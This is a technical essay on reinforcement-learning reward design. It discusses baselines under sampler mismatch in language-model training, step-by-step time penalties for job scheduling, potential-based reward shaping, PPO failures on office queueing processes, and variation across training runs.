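A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if the agent draws its actions from the policy it is updating. Many language-model programs break this condition by reusing older answers or never sampling unlikely words. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that, with negative rewards, REINFORCE is reliable only if the data come from a distribution close to the model's own.

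Suppose three possible next words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the program samples only from the first two, with probabilities of 0.667 and 0.333. A constant penalty of 1 then changes the words' parameters, on average, in proportion to −0.067, −0.033 and +0.1. The word that is never sampled becomes more likely, even though there is no evidence that it is a good choice. A constant positive reward would have the opposite effect.

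Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, proved that whenever the sampler favours likely words more than the policy does, a negative shift makes the policy more random and a positive shift makes it less random. Such a shift can arise even in GRPO, where the advantages in a group add up to zero. If a right answer of 100 words has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of 300 words has −1, the average per word is −0.5. When answers that exceed the length limit count as failures, long answers fail more often, so the average tends to be negative.

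Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model with restricted sampling, using two different baselines. With one, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3% in ten updates. With the other, which made the average advantage per word zero, accuracy rose to 83.5%. When sampling was unrestricted, both baselines led to about 84%.

Over 100 updates of a 2-billion-parameter model, the corrected baseline only delayed the instability. Wrong answers had more positions where the model was uncertain than right ones did, which left a smaller push towards randomness that grew over time. Calculating the model's probabilities over only the restricted set of words that the program samples from kept training stable, and accuracy ended at 69.2%. Reweighting each word by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the restriction, a standard correction for mismatched data, left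 98% of the drift in shorter runs, because no weight can make up for words that the program never samples.

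## Can the time taken be charged step by step without changing the task?

A designer can charge the agent for every minute that a job stays unfinished, as the minutes pass. Middelhuis and colleagues did this with the reward they proposed in place of the inverse-time reward:

r = −|C| · (t′ − t)

|C| is the number of unfinished jobs, including those that a worker is already handling. The current decision happens at time t and the next one at t′. With three unfinished jobs and eight minutes until the next decision, the agent receives −24.

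### Two ways to measure the same area

Suppose one worker handles three jobs. Job 1 arrives at minute 0 and needs 5 minutes of work, job 2 arrives at minute 2 and needs 3, and job 3 arrives at minute 3 and needs 1. After job 1, the worker chooses job 3 and then job 2.

| Period | Unfinished jobs | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 and 2 | −2 |
| 3 to 5 | 1, 2 and 3 | −6 |
| 5 to 6 | 2 and 3 | −2 |
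| 6 to 9 | 2 | −3 |

The rewards add up to −15. The three cycle times are 5, 7 and 3 minutes, which add up to 15.

To see why the totals match, draw the number of unfinished jobs against time. Each row of the table is a vertical slice under this curve, with the job count as its height and the elapsed time as its width. Each job is a horizontal strip of height 1 that runs from its arrival to its completion. The slices and the strips fill the same area. In symbols, let uⱼ(t) be 1 while job j is unfinished and 0 otherwise. Then

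sum of rewards = −∫ |C(t)| dt = −∫ Σⱼ uⱼ(t) dt = −Σⱼ ∫ uⱼ(t) dt = −(sum of cycle times)

The argument works for any number of workers and any order of service. If the clerk takes job 2 before job 3, the cycle times become 5, 6 and 6, and the rewards add up to −17. If the clerk takes job 3 before job 2, the total is 2 higher because the cycle times add up to two minutes less.

The formula requires the job count to stay constant between decisions. This holds in the simulations of Middelhuis and colleagues, because every arrival and every completed activity leads to a new decision. If several events fall between two decisions, the program has to calculate the charge for each interval between events and add up the results.

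This way of penalizing time was in use before it was applied to office work. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) used it to train Decima, a program that divides a computing cluster's machines among jobs. *A New Approach for Resource Scheduling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies a penalty of 1 per time step for each unfinished job. When the goal is to keep delays in proportion to job size, the penalty is 1/L per step for a job of length L. Each job's total penalty is then its cycle time divided by its length, so the same delay adds ten times as much penalty for a one-minute job as for a ten-minute job.

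### From the total to the mean

With a fixed set of jobs, minimising the total cycle time also minimises the mean. An office that never closes has no final total, and there the link comes from Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory:

L = λW

L is the average number of jobs in the system, λ is the number of arrivals per unit of time, and W is the mean cycle time. In the example, three jobs arrive in nine minutes, so λ is 1/3. W is 5, so the law gives L = 5/3, which is also the area of 15 divided by nine minutes.

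If the arrival rate is fixed, the policy that keeps the fewest jobs in the system on average also has the lowest mean cycle time. This follows from Little's law, which assumes a stable system, in which the queue does not grow without limit. The agent must also have no control over arrivals, because otherwise it could reduce the charges by turning jobs away, even if the remaining jobs took just as long.

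### When the run stops early

*Automated decision-making for dynamic task assignment at scale* (Lo Bianco, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025) proves the same equality for runs that stop at a fixed time. Its reward multiplies the job count by the elapsed time for each event since the last decision, then adds the results. The theorem applies only when γ = 1, with each unfinished job counted for the time it has accumulated by the end.

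Suppose the three-job run stops at minute 7, when Job 2 has been in the office for five minutes. The time penalties total −13, matching the 5 + 5 + 3 minutes the three jobs have spent there. But a program that gives each reward only when the next decision arrives would leave out the last minute, so it has to add a final penalty at the cut-off.

Even with that penalty, the agent is not penalized for the time that job 2 still needs after minute 7. An agent that can tell when the run will stop so has little reason to start a large job near the end. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* reports that Decima could learn to put off large jobs until the cut-off, which is the best strategy for a fixed run. In continuous use, the same strategy left some jobs waiting indefinitely.

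Decima's designers dealt with this by ending each training run at a random time, drawn from an exponential distribution. The expected time remaining is the same however long a run has lasted, so the agent cannot anticipate the end. They began with short runs, because an untrained agent quickly builds up a queue that a competent one would never face, and lengthened them as training went on. Ending runs this way has the same effect on expected charges as discounting by elapsed time, so it leaves a small bias that shrinks as the average run gets longer. Middelhuis and colleagues avoided the problem by continuing each run until every job was complete.

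Discounting breaks the equality because it shrinks the penalty for later minutes. If a job arrives at the start and γ applies once per minute, the total penalty for finishing it in T minutes is (1−γ^T)/(1−γ). The table applies this formula to the two pairs of jobs that the inverse-time reward ranked wrongly.

| Cycle times | Cost at γ = 1 | Cost at γ = 0.99 | Cost at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 11 | 10.56 | 7.51 |
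| 5 and 5 | 10 | 9.80 | 8.19 |

The ranking is correct at γ = 0.99 but wrong at γ = 0.9, and it flips at about 0.95. Longer jobs need a γ closer to 1.

### Guidance that cancels out

Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, can easily change the task. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

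The slides simplify this to a task with a penalty of 1 per step and an extra reward of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the step back also carries an extra penalty of 3, the round trip earns −2, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to each reward

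F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, making this a telescoping sum. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state, so if the final potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

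Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a nonzero final potential can make an agent prefer the wrong outcome. In one example, the agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its reward is lower. The potential must therefore be zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

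Ng and colleagues also proved a converse in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. According to the abstract, any other added reward can lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. Porteus had already published the invariance result in operations research in 1975, according to the course notes *Reward Shaping*.

### The job count as a shaped completion penalty

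The job-count reward fits this theorem, with the completion penalty as the original reward and minus the total age of all unfinished jobs as the potential. At γ = 1, shaping penalizes the agent for the increase in total age, which is the number of unfinished jobs times the elapsed time. When a job of age 5 finishes, it leaves the total, so the potential rises by 5, which cancels the completion penalty of −5 and leaves a reward of −|C|(t′−t).

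Charging step by step does not change the task if every job finishes, because the final potential is then zero. If some jobs never finish, the theorem would require the program to cancel their charges at the end, which would restore the completion penalty's incentive to leave jobs unfinished. The job-count reward keeps those charges, so it changes the task only in the case where the completion penalty was faulty.

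Rewarding changes in the queue is a different design. *(Near-)Pareto-Optimal Synthesized OS-Level Scheduling for Serverless Systems* (2026), which schedules short tasks in cloud computing, also aims to minimise the area under the curve of waiting tasks. But its reward is the change from one step to the next in a pressure score, which depends mainly on the number of tasks that have not started. If a fall in pressure P earns a reward, the undiscounted rewards add up to the starting pressure minus the final pressure, however long the queue was in between. With γ below 1, over a long run, they add up to

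P₀ − (1−γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …)

which does charge for the pressure at every step. This design therefore depends on discounting, whereas the job-count reward is exact only without it.

### Why the theorem does not promise faster learning

The theorem compares policies by their returns and does not cover how quickly an algorithm finds the best one. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) observed that Ng and colleagues had demonstrated faster learning in experiments but had done little to analyse which potentials speed learning up and which slow it down. They proposed an explanation based on the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. The amount of experience their algorithm needs grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states.

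Shaping with a final potential of zero lowers the return that follows any state s by Φ(s), so for REINFORCE it is a change of baseline. Under the completion penalty, the return after a decision includes the time that unfinished jobs had already spent in the office. The job-count reward removes this past time, which the decision could not affect.

GRPO gains nothing from the change because it scores whole attempts. If all the attempts in a group start from the same state and finish every job, penalizing time at each step gives each attempt the same total as penalizing it at completion. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as starting the value estimates at the potentials. A good potential is therefore a good initial estimate of the values. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value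 of each state under the best policy, which the designer usually does not know.

Charging at every step also does not always provide useful information at every step. If the clerk assigns a slow worker and the next event is a new arrival, the charge for that period is the same as with a fast worker. The difference appears only when the slow worker finishes late, and by then many other decisions have also affected the job count.

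### The same decision early and late in a run

Middelhuis and colleagues suggest two reasons why PPO usually failed to find the best policy with this reward. First, every reward is negative, though a good baseline would largely correct for this. Second, the return after a decision depends on how much of the run is left, so the same action in the same state is followed by fewer penalties late in the run than early on.

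In the N-system, for example, one job arrives every two time units on average, and the best policy has a mean cycle time of 5.8, so by Little's law about 2.9 jobs are unfinished on average. A run of 2,500 jobs lasts about 5,000 time units and has a total return of about −14,500. The expected remaining return is about −7,250 halfway through the run and about −290 when 100 time units are left.

The agent does not observe how much of the run remains, so a critic with the same information has to give one estimate for states that look identical. The best single estimate is about −7,250. Almost all early actions then look thousands of points worse than expected, and almost all late ones look thousands of points better. The estimate's error has a standard deviation of about 4,200, while a good assignment may save only a few time units.

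As with any badly chosen baseline, this error averages out over enough data but adds a lot of noise. Judging each action by r + V(s′) − V(s) removes most of the noise, since both estimates contain nearly the same error, but it introduces a bias. A critic with a clock would raise its estimate by about 2.9 for every time unit that passes, because fewer charges remain. Without a clock, the critic misses this increase, so any action followed by a longer wait looks worse. Postponing leaves a worker idle, which tends to delay the next completion, so part of the apparent disadvantage of postponing is just the passage of time.

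Pardo and colleagues observed this problem in simulated control tasks. When PPO received the time remaining as an input, its critic learned that the expected return shrinks as the end approaches. Without that input, the critic learned a constant. At γ = 0.99, the agent without the time input often matched the other agent at first and then stopped improving, because better agents reached the time limit more often. At γ = 1, its performance often collapsed.

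Middelhuis and colleagues also used γ = 1 for the job-count reward, as the equality requires, but 0.999 for the other rewards. They did not test PPO with a clock, so it is unclear how much of PPO's failure comes from the critic.

### Making the returns comparable

The simplest remedy is to give the critic the time or the number of jobs remaining. The policy does not need this information, and without it the agent is less able to neglect large jobs near the end. Decima's training used a baseline with the same effect, the average return from the same point in other runs. It also repeated each sequence of arrivals in several runs and averaged only over those, so that a burst of large jobs did not make the preceding decision look bad. At loads above 75%, this roughly halved the mean completion time.

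They also subtracted a moving average of past rewards from each new reward, which keeps returns from growing with the length of the run. With these changes, REINFORCE learned well from the job-count reward. On a real cluster with continuous arrivals, Decima's mean completion time was 29% lower than the best hand-tuned rule's.

Discounting also makes early and late returns more comparable, because it limits how far ahead rewards count. In *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dai and Gluzman (2020) trained PPO on queueing networks using discounting and two other methods of reducing noise. One of them splits long simulations when the system returns to a chosen state, such as having no jobs. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that discounting reduced noise more than the other methods, though it introduces bias, and that PPO came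 within 1% of the best possible result on one small network.

These measures may not be enough if the untrained policy is very poor. In *QGym*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) trained PPO with discounting and a penalty for every waiting job. Plain PPO failed to keep the queues under control in any of their networks. In one with two queues and two servers, the average total queue length was about 8,800, compared with 40 under a simple rule. When they prevented PPO from assigning servers to empty queues, the average fell to 44. The reward was the same, so the main obstacle was wasted server time. The restriction did not help in a simulated hospital with 497 beds, where the queue was still about 50 times as long as under the simple rule.

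Lo Bianco and colleagues had more success with PPO on five larger processes, with up to 559 workers. They based four on records of real work, such as loan applications at a Dutch bank, and one on artificial records from Microsoft. The table shows mean cycle times in hours for PPO, random assignments, and a rule that always chooses the assignment with the shortest expected duration. PPO trained only on seven-day runs.

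| Process | Random, 7 days | Shortest first, 7 days | PPO, 7 days | Shortest first, 28 days | PPO, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 2012 | 17.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Loans, 2017 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
| Microsoft example | 47.4 | 38.4 | 37.9 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| University office | 31.6 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 33.2 | 33.0 |
| Machinery production | 52.9 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

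Over seven days, PPO was significantly better than the rule on both loan processes and in the university office. Over 28 days, only its advantage on the 2017 loans remained significant, but that advantage had grown to about 20%. On the Microsoft example, PPO had learned the rule itself and chose the same assignment as the rule in all 1,000 sampled situations.

In early experiments, Lo Bianco and colleagues had found a completion penalty ineffective on these processes, which suggests that step-by-step charges helped. But the team also made the task easier to learn. The agent could not postpone, it made a decision only when it had at least two options, and every activity took its average time during training. Its neural network also represented each possible assignment separately, along with the assignment's expected duration. The agent had no clock, so PPO can learn from the job-count reward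 without one, at least on runs of a week.

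## How far can results swing between environments when only the reward changes?

Middelhuis and colleagues trained PPO with four rewards on six simulated office processes, each small enough for them to calculate the best policy. With the inverse-time reward, the agent matched the best policy in one process, but in another its jobs took about 345 times as long as necessary. With the job-count reward, the agent came within 1% of the best policy in that second process, but could not keep the queue under control in three others.

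### Six small processes

Every process has two activities and two workers, and a new job arrives every two time units on average. The processes differ in where the difficulty lies, as *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* explains:

- Under low load, queues are short, so the choice of worker matters most. Under high load, jobs spend most of their time waiting.
- With a slow server, one worker is experienced and the other is especially slow at one activity, so it can pay to wait for the faster one.
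- In the slow-downstream process, both workers are equally fast, so only the order of work matters. The best rule is to do the second activity whenever possible, because that finishes a job.
- In the N-system, one worker can do both activities and the other only one.
- In the parallel process, a job needs both activities, in either order.

Middelhuis and colleagues found the best policies by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of every state's value until the estimates settle. They capped each queue at 100 jobs to keep the number of states finite. These policies are the best for an agent that sees only what their agents saw, and in the parallel process the agents could not see which jobs were half finished. In that process, a rule that always served the oldest job did 2.7% better than the value-iteration policy, although the difference was within chance variation.

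### PPO under four rewards

The table gives the optimality gap, the percentage by which a policy's mean cycle time exceeds that of the best policy.

| Process | Best mean cycle time | PPO, inverse-time reward | PPO, job-count reward | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low load | 5.7 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| High load | 18.0 | 10% | 3,801% | 101% |
| Slow server | 11.7 | 2% | 6,083% | 95% |
| Slow downstream | 10.1 | 0% | 2,422% | 15% |
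| N-system | 5.8 | 34,440% | 1% | 12% |
| Parallel | 9.7 | 15% | 41% | 16% |

Agents trained with the other two rewards, the completion bonus and the completion penalty, never beat the random policy. The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid finishing jobs. With the bonus, a good policy and a mediocre one earn rewards at the same rate as long as the queue doesn't keep growing, because jobs then leave as fast as they arrive. Only discounting makes their returns differ. Under high load, the best policy cuts the mean cycle time from the random policy's 36 time units to 18. This brings each bonus forward by about 27 decisions, which raises its discounted value by less than 3% at γ = 0.999.

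The inverse-time reward suits the slow-downstream process because the agent receives it as soon as a job finishes, and the best rule there is to finish jobs whenever possible. Under the job-count reward, starting either activity brings the same penalty at first, and the benefit of the right choice appears only later. In the N-system, immediate rewards led the agent to serve only one queue, whereas the job-count reward penalized it for every neglected job. Immediate reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agent also receives the completion bonus immediately.

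### Why the gaps are so large

A gap of 3,801% under high load corresponds to a mean cycle time of about 700 time units, which a modest loss of capacity is enough to produce. Suppose a job arrives every 2 time units but the agent works about 22% too slowly and finishes one only every 2.56. Each job then takes 0.56 units longer than the one before, so the average delay over 2,500 jobs is 0.56 × 1,250 = 700. By the same calculation, a shortfall of only about 9% would produce the gap of 2,422% in the slow-downstream process.

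These gaps also depend on run length. If each run had 5,000 jobs instead of 2,500, a queue that grows throughout would produce roughly twice the gap. The figures in the thousands are therefore best read as a sign that the queue kept growing, and are little use for ranking the failed policies.

The processes had little spare capacity to absorb mistakes. In the slow-server process, *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes* found that workers were busy almost all the time once arrivals rose by 10%. The study's random policy also had an advantage over PPO because it always made an assignment when one was possible. A PPO agent could postpone assignments, and postponing too often wastes capacity that the random policy would use.

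### Trying every action in simulation

Middelhuis and colleagues then trained agents with the same job-count reward but a different algorithm, based on rollouts. A rollout is a simulated continuation from a given state. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a greedy policy and collects 5,000 random states.
2. In each state, it tries every allowed action in 100 rollouts. Each rollout takes that action first and then follows the current policy, for 100 decisions in all.
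3. It labels the state with the action that had the highest average return.
4. It trains a neural network to predict these labels, which gives a new policy.
5. It keeps the new policy only if that policy does better in full simulations, and then repeats the process, ten times in all.

The algorithm tests all actions in a state with the same random numbers, so a burst of arrivals affects every action alike and largely cancels out of the comparison. PPO evaluates an action from runs in which everything else varies too. Fixed-length rollouts also prevent returns from shrinking towards the end of a run.

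In all six processes, the resulting policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The gaps ranged from −0.3% to 3.8%, with the largest under high load, where the results were also the noisiest. A rollout of 100 decisions covers less time when events come quickly, which could have distorted the comparison between actions, so Middelhuis and colleagues also trained on a version with equal time steps. They found no significant difference.

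The rollouts succeeded with the job-count reward, so the reward was sound and PPO had failed to learn from it. This does not show which part of PPO was at fault, because the two methods differed in several ways. The rollouts started from a greedy policy, so the agent did not have to learn to control the queue from nothing. They also used far more simulation: with two allowed actions per state, ten rounds require about a billion simulated decisions, whereas the earlier study stopped PPO after at most 20 million. Finally, rollouts need a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

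Middelhuis and colleagues did not run the rollout algorithm with the inverse-time reward. Doing so in the N-system would have helped to show whether the reward or PPO caused the queue to be neglected.

The published version, *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025), adds larger processes, on which the rollout method matched or beat the best simple rules. A later chapter of the same research changed the agent's actions instead, having it choose among simple rules rather than individual assignments. According to *Resource Allocation in Business Processes with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this reduced cycle time by an average of 6.5% on the six small processes compared with the best single rule for each.

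### What else differed between the rewards

The comparison of PPO agents varied the discount factor as well as the reward, because the job-count reward used a different discount factor from the others. All four rewards used the same PPO settings, which the earlier study had tuned with the inverse-time reward on a larger process that joined all six in sequence. That search selected the lowest of the three learning rates it tried, 0.00003, so a lower one might have worked better.

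Settings that suit one reward can be wrong for another. In *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024) ran REINFORCE with 800 randomly chosen learning rates on a simple task with a small reward nearby and a larger one further away. Rates below the best one usually still led to a good policy, but more slowly, while higher rates often made the agent commit to poor actions before it had explored enough. PPO's performance also dropped sharply above its best learning rate. Gradient size varies from problem to problem, so a learning rate that is safe on one task can be too high on another, even with an optimiser that rescales the updates.

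The rewards in the office processes also differed greatly in size. With the inverse-time reward, a job earns at most 1 and takes at least two decisions, so at γ = 0.999 the critic has to predict returns of at most about 500. With the job-count reward, the best policy's return over a whole run is about −14,000 under low load and −45,000 under high load, and a poor policy's return is many times more negative.

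With the job-count reward, PPO generally did worse where these returns were larger. It did well in the two processes where the best mean cycle time is below 6, missed the best time by 41% in the parallel process, where that time is 9.7, and failed to control the queue in the three processes where it is above 10. The inverse-time reward shows no such pattern. With only six processes, the effect of larger returns can't be separated from that of longer queues, but the pattern is consistent with a critic that could not fit such large returns.

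*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) gives evidence that an inaccurate critic can make PPO fail. On a simulated one-legged robot, PPO failed completely when each pass through the data updated the networks only once, which left the critic's estimates far from the true returns. Giving the critic more updates was enough to make a plain policy gradient match PPO on several standard tasks. Popular software libraries give the critic between 5 and 80 updates per batch by default, so the same reward may succeed in one library and fail in another.

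PPO can learn to control heavily loaded queues if it is adapted to them. Dai and Gluzman extended the theory behind PPO to queues of unlimited length and to long-run average costs. Dai's *RL for Operations* reports results for their method on six networks with 6 to 21 job classes and servers that were busy 90% of the time. The method beat the best of four standard rules on every network, by 3% to 10%.

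Middelhuis and colleagues do not report how many training runs produced each result. They tested each policy in 300 simulations, which measures how much one trained policy's results vary but not how much results might vary between training runs. The earlier study is a partial check because it used the inverse-time reward and nearly the same set-up.

| Process | Mean cycle time, earlier study | Mean cycle time, later study |
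|---|---|---|
| Low load | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| High load | 17.9 | 19.8 |
| Slow server | 11.5 | 11.9 |
| Slow downstream | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Parallel | 10.8 | 11.2 |

The largest difference is about 11%, and the agent neglected a queue in the N-system both times. The inverse-time results therefore look repeatable. No similar check exists for the failures with the job-count reward.

### Nine training signals for planning

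Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) found much smaller differences in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*. They compared nine training signals on nine kinds of planning problem, called domains, from a 2023 planning competition. Solving a planning problem means finding a sequence of actions that achieves a list of sub-goals, such as delivering every package. The aim was to achieve as many sub-goals as possible and, among equally successful plans, to find the shortest.

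The agent had 30 seconds per problem and went through the whole set ten times, with three training runs for each signal. The network and other settings stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in three of the domains and the average over all nine.

| Training signal | Blocks | Transport | Spanner | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sub-goals true at the end | 62.9 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 40.4 |
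| Same, minus a charge per step | 61.9 | 72.0 | 76.2 | 39.1 |
| Same, with shaping from an estimate of the remaining distance | 70.2 | 72.7 | 79.9 | 41.6 |
| Change in the number of true sub-goals | 60.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 39.5 |
| Same, minus a charge per step | 54.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 | 38.6 |
| Same, minus a charge that shrinks with time | 54.5 | 70.0 | 76.3 | 38.9 |
| Increases beyond the highest number so far | 50.5 | 30.7 | 74.1 | 32.6 |
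| Relative change in the number | 22.6 | 29.3 | 78.8 | 28.1 |
| Preferences between pairs of attempts | 6.0 | 11.8 | 81.5 | 23.5 |

The first six signals finished within three percentage points of each other because several of them rank attempts the same way. Without discounting, the changes in the number of true sub-goals add up to the final number minus the starting number, so rewarding the changes ranks attempts exactly as rewarding the final number does. The same equivalence holds between the two versions with a constant penalty per step. Shaping from an estimated distance also preserves the ranking if the final potential is zero.

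The shrinking charge is δ/(t+1) − δ/(t+2) at step t, where δ is smaller than the value of one sub-goal. Over a plan of n steps, the charges add up to

δ − δ/(n+1)

so the agent in effect receives an inverse-time reward of δ/(n+1) on top of the sub-goals. The total charge never reaches δ, so a shorter plan can never make up for a missing sub-goal. In theory this matches the goal well, but in practice it solved slightly fewer problems than the plain final count.

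### Rewards for undoing progress

The larger differences come from reward signals that treat lost progress differently. Suppose an agent has delivered one package, delivers a second and then picks it up again. If the reward is the change in the number of deliveries, the agent gains 1 and then loses 1. If the reward is the relative change, it gains 1 but then loses only 1/2. It therefore gains 1/2 each time it repeats the cycle, much as the simulated bicycle earned rewards by riding in circles.

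The signal that rewards only new highs has no such loop, but it doesn't penalise the agent for undoing a delivery. Both signals did badly in Transport, where the agent can undo deliveries. In Blocks, where it can take apart a finished tower, both did worse than the plain change.

In Spanner, a tightened nut stays tight, so the number of true sub-goals never falls, and rewarding new highs in that number is the same as rewarding changes in it. Policies trained with these two rewards solved 74.1% and 76.9% of the problems, respectively. In Rovers, where sub-goals are also permanent, they solved 53.4% and 52.0%. Since the rewards are identical in these domains, differences of this size come from chance alone.

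The preference-based signal replaces PPO's update with direct preference optimization, which trains the policy to make the better of two attempts more likely, so it isn't a reward in the usual sense. Shuhailo and colleagues attribute its low score mainly to having too few attempts to compare. Even so, it did best of all in Spanner.

The averages also understate the differences, because no signal solved more than 13% of the problems in four of the nine domains. Differences between rewards are hard to see when nearly every attempt fails. In the other five domains, the averages range from 38% to 71%, compared with 24% to 42% over all nine.

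Shaping the reward by estimated distance solved the most problems overall but often produced much longer plans, as in Rovers. Rewarding changes in the number of sub-goals often produced the shortest plans, so a designer who wants short plans might prefer it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Shuhailo and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward had a limited effect with PPO in their setting, and warn that this may not hold in other domains. Most of their reward signals encourage nearly the same behaviour, whereas the four rewards in the office study differ in whether speed matters and whether unfinished work is penalised.

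The tasks also respond differently to mistakes. When a planning agent fails a problem, the problem counts as unsolved and the agent starts the next one afresh. A clerk who falls behind has a longer queue for the rest of the run, and the mean cycle time has no upper limit. The same loss of skill might reduce the share of solved planning problems by a few percentage points but make the mean cycle time many times longer.

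### The same reward, trained again

Some of the variation between environments would appear even if the reward stayed the same. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the program's random choices) between runs. About 30% of runs failed on a task where the agent had to swing up a pendulum. Scores ranged from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000 on a task where a two-legged robot had to stand up.

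Results varied much less on other tasks. On 21 tasks that PPO and three other algorithms could all learn to some extent, the middle 90% of PPO's runs covered an average of 29% of the possible score range. Soft Actor-Critic covered 20%, and the steadiest algorithm, which also learns a model of its environment, covered 12%. Normalising the values inside PPO's networks reduced its variation, but the same change did not help Soft Actor-Critic.

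If 30% of runs fail, three runs will all succeed about a third of the time, and two or more will fail about a fifth of the time. A study with three runs could therefore make the same reward look reliable or unreliable. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), researchers now usually report 5 to 20 runs.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that a comparison needs about 16 × (σ/d)² runs per method, where d is the difference to be detected and σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99.

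In the planning study, this formula suggests that three runs were just enough to separate the two best overall averages, 41.6% and 40.4%, because the averages varied little between runs. In Blocks, the same two signals differed by more, 7.3 points, but separating them would take about nine runs because the results were noisier. The difference of about 40 points in Transport is clear even with three runs. These estimates are rough because three runs give only a rough value for σ.

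Even fixing the seed may not make a result repeatable. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained PPO to choose shares for an investment portfolio. Repeated runs with one seed on the same machine gave returns between 83% below and 307% above the benchmark, a spread about 70% as wide as that across 100 seeds. The runs differed because the graphics processor did its arithmetic in varying orders, which can change tiny rounding errors. As with the clerk's queue, small differences in behaviour led to large differences in results. Pairs of runs that started from identical networks held about 14 of their 15 shares in common on an average day, yet their returns differed by up to 311 percentage points.

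### Changing only the scale

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant need not change what the agent learns, as with GRPO. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves the same for any standard policy gradient that normalises its returns in a similar way. The proof covers only the policy update, so a critic trained on the original returns can still have trouble with their size.

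Even a change in how rewards are scaled can make training unreliable. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs that solve optimisation problems. Changing one estimate in the formula that normalises the reward lowered the average pass rate from 97.8% to 70.4%, with the prompt, weights, data and training budget kept the same. The three runs behind the lower average scored 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so two of them caused the drop.

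Scaling one part of a reward changes the task, and the effect can depend on the environment. *Building2Building* (2026) trained PPO to control heating and cooling, with a reward for keeping the right temperature and a penalty for using energy. To make the penalty comparable between buildings, it divided energy use by the average for a simple controller in the same type of building and climate, then tried penalty weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. Temperatures hardly changed in a medium-sized office, but in a small office the agent switched the system off at high weights.

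## How can a reward be tested before a full training run?

A designer can find many faulty rewards with arithmetic alone, by listing a few behaviours the agent might fall into, adding up the rewards each would earn, and checking whether the totals rank the behaviours in the intended order. Running the untrained policy for a few hundred episodes then shows whether the returns differ enough for the agent to learn from them.

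### Five behaviours of a delivery robot

A robot has three parcels to deliver. One goes to the next room, and the other two go upstairs. The run ends when all three have arrived, when the robot shuts itself down, or at a deadline of 100 steps. Consider five behaviours:

- Fast: the parcels arrive at steps 5, 10 and 15.
- Slow: they arrive at steps 20, 40 and 60.
- Easy only: the first parcel arrives at step 5 and the others never do.
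- None: the robot wanders until the deadline.
- Shutdown: the robot switches itself off after one step.

The designer prefers them in this order, with the last two equally bad. The table gives the return of each, without discounting unless it shows a value of γ.

| Reward | Fast | Slow | Easy only | None | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 per parcel | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same bonus, γ = 0.99 | 2.72 | 2.03 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
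| Same bonus, γ = 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Inverse-time reward | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
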